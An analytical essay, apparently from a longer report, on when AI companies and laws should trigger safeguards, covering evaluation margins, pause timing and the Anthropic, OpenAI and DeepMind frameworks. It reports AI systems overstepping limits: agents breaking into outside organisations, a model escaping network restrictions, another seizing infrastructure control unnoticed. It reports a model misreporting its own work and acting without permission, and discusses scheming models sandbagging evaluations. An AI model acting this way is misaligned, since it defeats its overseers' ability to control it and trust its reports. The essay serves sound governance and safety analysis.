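Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a promise to pause training while Anthropic built the safeguards, so its safety margin left no room for growth during that time. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern, and Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, as well as every three months. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning would be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test. Effective computing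 power also counts improvements in training methods, so these factors can't be put straight into the formula. The policy has changed a great deal since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

A company that intends to pause can use a higher trigger, but it must correctly judge its willingness to pause. Suppose ability doubles every four months, and the company sets the trigger at two fifths of D but keeps training after the alarm. In the worst case, its AI will already be at the dangerous level when the alarm goes off, six months before the safeguard is ready.

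### What the formula assumes

The formula treats ability as one quantity that can be doubled or divided by seven, but real thresholds are rarely defined that way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. For example, nobody knows how to calculate one seventh of "able to give meaningful help to a novice".

In practice, testers create a margin by choosing an easier task than the one they fear. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within some margin of it, and having experts agree on the threshold when they design the test, so that they don't argue about it after seeing the results. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes "yellow lines", early-warning levels at which more rigorous testing and safety measures begin, below the red lines that mark extreme danger.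 The formula can be used to estimate how early the warning needs to come, which changes when progress speeds up, but not to determine which easier task corresponds to a seventh of the danger.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put ability on a single scale. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons with more tasks and found that they had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the trigger should be about a quarter of D with the first doubling time, a sixth with the second and a thirteenth with the third.

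The same update shows how uncertain u is. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same, and the time horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent. METR attributed the changes mostly to the new tasks and random noise, so they don't show that a model was hiding anything. But a developer relying on the old GPT-5 figure would have needed a u of slightly more than 1.5 just to allow for the choice of tasks. If a scheming model deliberately did badly, the true factor could be much larger.

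The error is also likely to grow as models approach the dangerous level. In March, METR (2026) warned that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of its tasks. One correction lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI quoted David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating every test result as a lower bound. That is sensible, but a company still wouldn't know how far above the bound the true value might be.

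Estimates of d depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's own data that ability on real work inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Real work is messier than test tasks, which probably matters a lot for an AI that would have to sabotage a long research project. It may matter less for hacking, where an attack clearly works or doesn't. A company might reasonably use a longer doubling time for research sabotage than for hacking.

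The formula also assumes that d stays the same while the company builds the safeguard, which won't be true if AI speeds up AI research. If ability doubles every four months until the alarm and every two months after it, the trigger in the example drops from a seventh of D to about a twentieth. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

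Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to test more often or lower its alert level if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. When the safeguard is slow to build, lowering the alert level is more useful, because testing more often reduces only E.

D may be the least certain number, since nobody has seen an AI cause a catastrophe. If the danger starts at half the level a company assumed, the company's trigger is twice as high as it should be. METR found this kind of mistake in Anthropic's February report, which did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before the stage its argument covered.

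### Too early and too late

One drawback of a very low trigger is lost benefits, because a model that can help with dangerous biology can usually help with medicine too. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and one warned that setting them too early could hinder beneficial work. Another thought that as red lines became more concrete, they had less to do with the danger people were worried about.

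A safeguard built early may also not suit later models. A company might spend a year learning to monitor a model that writes out its reasoning, then find that the next model does most of its reasoning silently. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He nonetheless argued, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), that companies should release early versions of their risk measures and improve them, as they do with products. A company that has monitored harmless models for a year has at least learned how many false alarms its staff can handle.

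False alarms also damage credibility. If a threshold is crossed and the safeguards come on, but nothing bad happens, staff may take the next threshold less seriously, even if the safeguards prevented the harm. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes something similar on a larger scale. It imagines people in 2020 promising to pause if AI seemed deceptive, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI has since done all of these things, and the essay argues that people should now do what they would have promised. The imagined triggers may simply have been too low, but a company can say that about any threshold once it has been crossed. This is a good reason to write down in advance why the threshold is where it is.

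Acting too late usually does less harm than acting too early, but occasionally it does far more. Bengio and colleagues think being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. The case for acting early is easiest to accept for preparation, because a company can build a safeguard without switching it on. Switching it on is a separate decision, and how sure the company should be that the safeguard is needed depends on how burdensome it is.

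Suppose running a safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit a month, and going without it would cause an average loss of 20 units a month once the danger had begun. The safeguard is worth running once the chance that the danger has begun exceeds 1 in 20. If a pause prevented the same loss but caused a loss of 10 units a month, it would be worthwhile only above 1 in 2. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse will want almost every safeguard running already. But on any estimate of the harm, a company should keep logs long before it is sure enough of the danger to stop development, so it makes little sense to use the same threshold for every safeguard.

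### Slow safeguards and fast ones

The time needed to build a safeguard makes an enormous difference to the trigger. With tests every three months that understate ability by a factor of 1.5, the highest safe triggers are:

| Time to build the safeguard | Ability doubles every 12 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about half of D | a third of D |
| 6 months | two fifths of D | a seventh of D |
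| 24 months | a seventh of D | less than a hundredth of D |

The last figure means that a test can't help a company decide when to begin, because any model worth testing would already be past the threshold for starting. A company that will need a safeguard that takes two years to build should therefore start without waiting for a test.

Strong security is the clearest case of a safeguard that needs an early start. An attacker needs only one weak point, so a company has to change how it stores its models, what its staff can access, which suppliers it uses and much else. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic had to greatly increase hiring in security and other teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard in time. Starting early is also safe because security helps against many dangers, so it remains useful even if a company turns out to have been wrong about one of them, such as biological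 weapons.

Other safeguards may depend on science that nobody has done yet. METR wrote in 2023 that adequate protection might require major advances that take a long and unpredictable time if an AI could cause human extinction, or could hasten that point by automating AI research. It suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause in that case. L is unknown for such a safeguard, so no trigger is low enough to guarantee that it will be ready in time.

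A company can add some protections within days or weeks, such as restricting who may use a model, cutting off its internet access, or blocking a new trick users have found. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that promises to fix a dangerous deployment within a month of learning that its risk will exceed the limit. In one simulation, someone discovers a way around nearly all of the model's refusals, and the risk passes the limit three months later, so the developer can fix the problem before then if it notices early enough. The paper acknowledges that the one-month period is arbitrary. If an AI is already acting against its developer, the developer might have much less time to respond than when users have to learn a trick from one another.

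In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and wanted their approach to be "anytime", so that the company could apply its safeguards quickly whenever they became necessary. They therefore concentrated on measures that fit easily into the way developers already train and run models. They passed over some methods that might offer stronger guarantees, because it was unclear whether those would be ready.

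Shah and colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that AI can cause them. They assumed that AI's abilities would not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grew gradually. But they did not assume that progress would be slow in calendar time, since automated research might leave very little time to react. That caution was reasonable in 2025, and it looks more so now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

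Being able to act at any time still takes a lot of preparation. A company can switch on a monitor quickly only if it has already built the monitor, tried to defeat it and decided who responds to its alarms. Strong security can't be switched on quickly at all. Shah and colleagues suggest preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. For safeguards that take a long time to build, this works better than waiting for a test to show that the model has reached it.

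### When a pause buys most

How much a pause helps depends on when it happens. Carlsmith argues that if companies and governments will hold AI back only for a limited time, they should do it while AI is in the useful and controllable range. In an earlier pause, people would have to do most of the safety work without much help from AI. In a later one, they would be relying on AI that could already disempower humanity.

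Suppose a company can pause for six months in total. If AI makes its safety work 1.2 times as fast early on and five times as fast inside the range, an early pause yields about seven months' worth of work, and one inside the range yields 30.

Carlsmith then questions whether restraint works like a fixed budget. An early pause gives people practice in coordinating and building coalitions, leaves useful infrastructure behind, and makes later restraint seem less outlandish. In the example, moving one month of the pause to the early period loses about four months' worth of safety work. The company makes up that loss if the practice lengthens the later pause by at least 23 days. This is a low bar, but nobody has good evidence on whether a short early pause would lengthen a later one or use up the patience of investors and governments. Carlsmith finds no conclusive argument for saving restraint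 for the range, and treats the range as one possible focus for it.

Saving the pause for later also requires people to know when they have reached the range, and they might not be able to tell. And if AI can't do useful safety work in the range, extra months within it are worth little more than earlier ones. Carlsmith attributes to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the view that progress on alignment will first require people with enhanced abilities. On that view, there is no reason to save the pause for a time when AI can help.

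Preparation for a pause has to start well before the pause itself, even if the pause comes late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, distinguishes a halt to frontier AI development from an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a halt possible. The team favours an eventual halt, but argues that people who don't should still want the switch. If nobody has worked out how to monitor chips or enforce an agreement, governments won't be able to do either on the day they decide to. Companies have a smaller version of the same problem. A company that has promised investors a new model every few months will find it much harder to pause than one that has planned for it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

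Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap gives a more definite rule, which is that a company should by default pause when its AI is just capable enough for a handoff. The company should use most of its lead over competitors on that pause but keep some for afterwards, when the AIs in charge will need time to proceed safely. The reasoning is close to Carlsmith's. If the company pauses later, AI can do more work during the pause, and the systems people study will more closely resemble the ones they are worried about. The rule also seems to assume that good control measures keep the risk fairly low until the pause.

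An early failure of control, a large lead, or weak security can justify slowing down sooner. If security is weak and a rival country advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the rival will slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down early. The leader could then slow to the pace the rival would have kept without stealing.

Other exceptions favour continuing past the handoff level. The company might have a method that it is confident will prevent scheming in stronger AI, or it might need that AI for a plan other than a handoff. In a desperate case, the company's leaders refuse to slow down at all and the safety team can do nothing about it. The team might then have to wait to make its main effort until stronger AI can do the basic work faster.

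A pause rule needs a safety margin too. If ability is doubling every two months by then, a company that tests every three months could find its AI nearly three times as capable as the level where it meant to pause. It would have to test much more often as its AI approached that level.

A company also can't rely on a late pause for time to build control measures. The pause Anthropic planned in 2023 was supposed to come before a model was dangerous, so the company could have kept using its existing models while it built the missing safeguard. The roadmap's pause comes when the AI would already be dangerous without safeguards, and the company spends the pause using that AI as much as it can for safety research. Monitoring and security therefore have to be finished before the pause begins. Otherwise the company must also stop using the AI, and it loses the labour it delayed the pause to get.

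## The triggers that companies and laws use

If early transformative AI is dangerous, the best trigger for a safeguard is a model's measured ability, with the threshold set well below the dangerous level and the model tested before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Companies and legislators also use triggers that are easier to check, such as a company's revenue, the computing power used in training, or the release of a product, but most of these are poor guides to how dangerous a model is.

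### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few experts able to develop a new one. Another covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

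The remaining threshold, for misaligned AI, applies when people rely heavily on a system that has wide access to sensitive assets and is moderately capable of acting independently and using subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold fits the argument for early danger unusually well because it depends on the system's access and people's reliance on it as well as its ability. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

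Anthropic promises fairly little in response. Its policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For misaligned systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to issue reports every three to six months describing its models, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

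The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is wider for automated research. It recommends security that would probably defeat attackers backed by leading states, and internal controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, monitor AI development comprehensively, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at trying to break its own safeguards. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

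This is much weaker than Anthropic's original promise to pause until its safeguards were ready, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold:

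- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, in which case it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead;
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, in which case it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In the most likely situation, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously.

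Anthropic has also loosened the triggers themselves. In 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin from its first policy because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a margin should be. It also allowed up to six months of model improvements between full assessments, because it had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. That reason is reasonable, but if ability doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in six.

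The July 2026 version changed the research threshold to require that AI progress reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, and in a way that suggests further acceleration. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI labour makes up the loss. Progress continues at its earlier pace, so the model has not crossed the threshold, even though half the progress depends on AI. Anthropic's reason for excluding this case is that the earlier trend might just continue. The threshold makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, but it is less suitable for detecting early danger, because AI would already be doing much of the research and would have the access that makes sabotage possible.

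Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model above the research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model is above that threshold, and METR has already questioned its decision about the July models.

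### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical level. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a High model, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so its rule was to halt further development at that level until it had.

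On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy, but for self-improvement the Critical level comes very late. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that a model had met the second criterion. This threshold is well past the threefold mark for research labour, around which Larsen and Greenblatt expect scheming to become a serious concern.

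The High level for self-improvement probably comes closer to that point. It applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But the specific safeguard required at that level is security, which does little about a misaligned model that OpenAI is deliberately running. Among the High levels, only the one for hacking specifically requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past containment and monitoring could also undermine OpenAI's efforts to manage every other risk.

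OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but objects that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard would work. A company can almost always claim to have met a requirement that leaves this out.

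OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's preparedness team has done the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said it still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

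The 2025 version also removed several earlier protections. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and abolished the Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these levels had helped people judge how close a model was to danger, which a safety margin also requires. According to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. OpenAI now accepted high-risk releases with suitable safeguards, and left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose.

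### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. They cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Google added manipulation to its list five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

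A model that reaches one of these levels needs better security. Before release, it also needs a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company decides whether the safety case is good enough. For the AI research levels, Google extended this process to large-scale internal use. This is the right stage for the process if early systems are dangerous, though much depends on what counts as large-scale.

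Google also has exploratory levels for misalignment, based on a model's ability to reason about its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. As a first response, it suggests having an automated monitor read the model's reasoning. This was sensible when models wrote down most of their reasoning, but it provides less protection as they do more of it silently.

Google's commitments have always been conditional. In the second version, from February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the measures in it might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later.

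### Human misuse and misaligned systems

All three frameworks are more definite about misuse than about misalignment. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company knows roughly what to do: train the model to refuse, filter its answers, watch for suspicious accounts and make the model harder to steal. The frameworks mostly call for a report, an argument or further monitoring when a model might sabotage safety research. This is partly because developers understand misuse much better, but it means the promises are weakest on the danger that AI control is meant to address.

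Security helps against both theft and AI sabotage, but which one it is meant to stop affects its design. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, partly because it thought the danger from AI research came mostly from the AI sabotaging the company from within, rather than from theft. That is a fair reason to spend less on stopping thieves, provided the company spends more on watching the AI.

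The two kinds of trigger overlap most in hacking. The skill that lets a criminal attack a company also lets a misaligned model escape from one, so a single test can warn of both. Hacking was also the area where OpenAI's rules were first seriously tested, in 2026.

### What set off OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times between July and October 2026, for different reasons.

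| Response | What set it off |
|---|---|
| Halt to research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools, from August | Evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking |
| Two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | Both of the above |
| Pause in training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
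| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Poor results on alignment tests |

The August pause is the best case for capability thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

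Still, this appeared to fall short of the framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new security requirements. Those requirements could count as the missing specification, but then OpenAI would have written the standard after building the model, which a safety margin is supposed to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached the thresholds.

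OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and began releasing it on 3 September. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The widely available version could review code for flaws but would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack. Those limits address misuse by customers. They would not have prevented an earlier incident reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, in which an experimental version took administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure without staff noticing immediately.

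Anthropic said its own guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was not very convincing, because Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations.

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a model in training got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and used a public chatbot while looking for an answer. No capability threshold was involved. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again by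 attacking it. It abandoned the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

A company often can't say how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, but it can write down the assumptions it is relying on and stop when one turns out to be false. This kind of trigger is useful, but it has no safety margin because it works only after a safeguard has failed. It is a good rule if the first failure is likely to be small.

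OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company's own agents kept testing the new containment and found further weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI said it would restore wider access when its safeguards justified doing so, but did not say what standard they would have to meet.

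OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's inclinations, which the company's 2025 framework did not treat as a threshold. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more inclined to press ahead without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

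The decision is encouraging, but it wasn't a hard test of OpenAI's restraint. The previous Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A company would find it much harder to shelve a model that customers loved and only its safety team distrusted. Cancelling a release also doesn't reduce the risks of using the model internally.

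### Reviews at every stage

By November, OpenAI was relying less on thresholds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described three stages in a model's life: research, in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits built into its systems.

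For early transformative AI, the most important of these reviews is the one before internal deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. A review at this point works even if nobody has predicted which ability will be dangerous, as long as the reviewers are willing to refuse deployment. OpenAI has not published a standard requiring refusal and says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

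Safety cases are also unfinished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It also doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

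OpenAI, however, has linked the documents to the systems that run its research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks that each job still has permission to run. It can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it refuses all requests if it fails.

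Deciding to stop an AI may take much longer than carrying out the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. An AI working 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 hours of human work in that hour. Faster switches will not help much unless monitoring or human decisions also become faster.

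### What the laws count

A developer can escape any of these company rules by rewriting it. Laws are harder to change, but measuring a dangerous ability does not make the main ones apply.

| Law | In force | Main trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
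| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Offering a model in the EU, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

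The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois audits are the most important addition, because the laws otherwise leave developers to assess themselves.

California's law ties duties to measured danger indirectly, through developers' own frameworks. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and must follow its framework. It must also explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. But the developer chooses the thresholds and may change them if it publishes its reasons, so a company that weakens its framework can also weaken its legal duties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025),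 who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way of holding companies to account.

Some duties begin with release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when deploying it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, applies to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. This exception is very relevant to early danger.

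SB 53 also has a trigger that closely resembles scheming. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get past its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. For a loss of control without deception, the law requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack might not qualify on that ground. California has other ways to respond, and it sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

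Revenue and computing power are defensible as rough triggers for deciding which companies must examine their models closely. A company knows its revenue and can calculate the computing power for a training run before it starts. Neither number depends on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These triggers also spare small companies from duties that would make no sense for them.

Compute thresholds work badly when models can gain dangerous abilities with little compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better methods had driven recent gains in ability more than larger training runs had. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of all others at the time. If California counts operations the same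 way, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still have duties as a company if it has ever trained a larger model, but a new company with equally good methods and no large model might have none. The European threshold is ten times lower and would catch more of these models, though it will eventually have the same problem.

The revenue trigger could also miss an early transformative system, because a company that used its best model only to speed up its own research might earn very little from it. The large developers of 2026 all earn enough from other products to meet the trigger, so this gap does not yet affect them.

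### Whether European law covers testing

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may not be able to use these powers on the hacking exercises that caused the break-ins of 2026. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the exercises, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

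There are two good replies. The first is that the Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into a real company are acting in the real world. The lawyers could answer that the companies intended to test the agents in isolation, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a field trial. The second reply is that the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale, so it would be hard to apply to tests of a model that customers are already using. This reply doesn't cover unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

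The Commission seems to think it has a case. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. If the lawyers are right, European law would apply least during the stage when early systems may be most dangerous, and companies would have slightly more reason not to release their best models.

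### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, proposed a different kind of trigger on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want the leading companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

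Several companies would share this if-then commitment, so it addresses the problem that led Anthropic to stop promising to pause alone. Anthropic's policy makes a similar offer by committing the company to keep up with its competitors if they all have strong protections. The companies would also need someone to decide whether a safeguard was adequate. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

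The proposal needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't level off as quickly as scores on a benchmark that models have nearly solved. Ordinary text also contains no clues that a model is being tested for dangerous behaviour.

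Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. The first was that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models might predict text equally well even though, after further training, only one can work on a difficult project for days. The ability to carry out long projects is what matters for research sabotage or an attack on a network.

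Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the measure. A company trying to stay within a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, which is much easier to arrange than making it look better. Companies would at least have to agree on which text to use and who runs the test.

His other objection was that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Models also learn during reinforcement learning to chase rewards in ways their developers did not intend. A limit on perplexity might therefore lead to models that know no more than before but are better at acting on their own and less reliably aligned.

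A limit on perplexity might still help people keep reading their models' reasoning for longer, since models get better at silent reasoning as their pretraining improves. It would make more sense as one of several limits than as the only one. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called it an excellent sign that OpenAI had released perplexity figures for its own models over time. Companies could publish such figures every few months even if they never agreed on a limit.

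The level of the first limit matters more than how the companies measure it. A low enough limit on how far AI may exceed people could keep it within the range that people can control. But on the early-danger view, a system no better than people could already cause a catastrophe, given enough copies and access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were often foolish, and a limit set above human ability might not have applied to them.

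## What changes if superintelligence is the main danger

A limit set above human ability makes more sense if superintelligence is the main danger. Many people who worry about AI think it is, and some of them believe control research deals with a small part of the problem or even makes the larger part worse.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth made the best-known case for this view in January 2025, in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He notes that control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to control a superintelligence, so they are relying on early systems to help people align later ones. If early AI merely does no harm, the harder problem of aligning those later systems remains.

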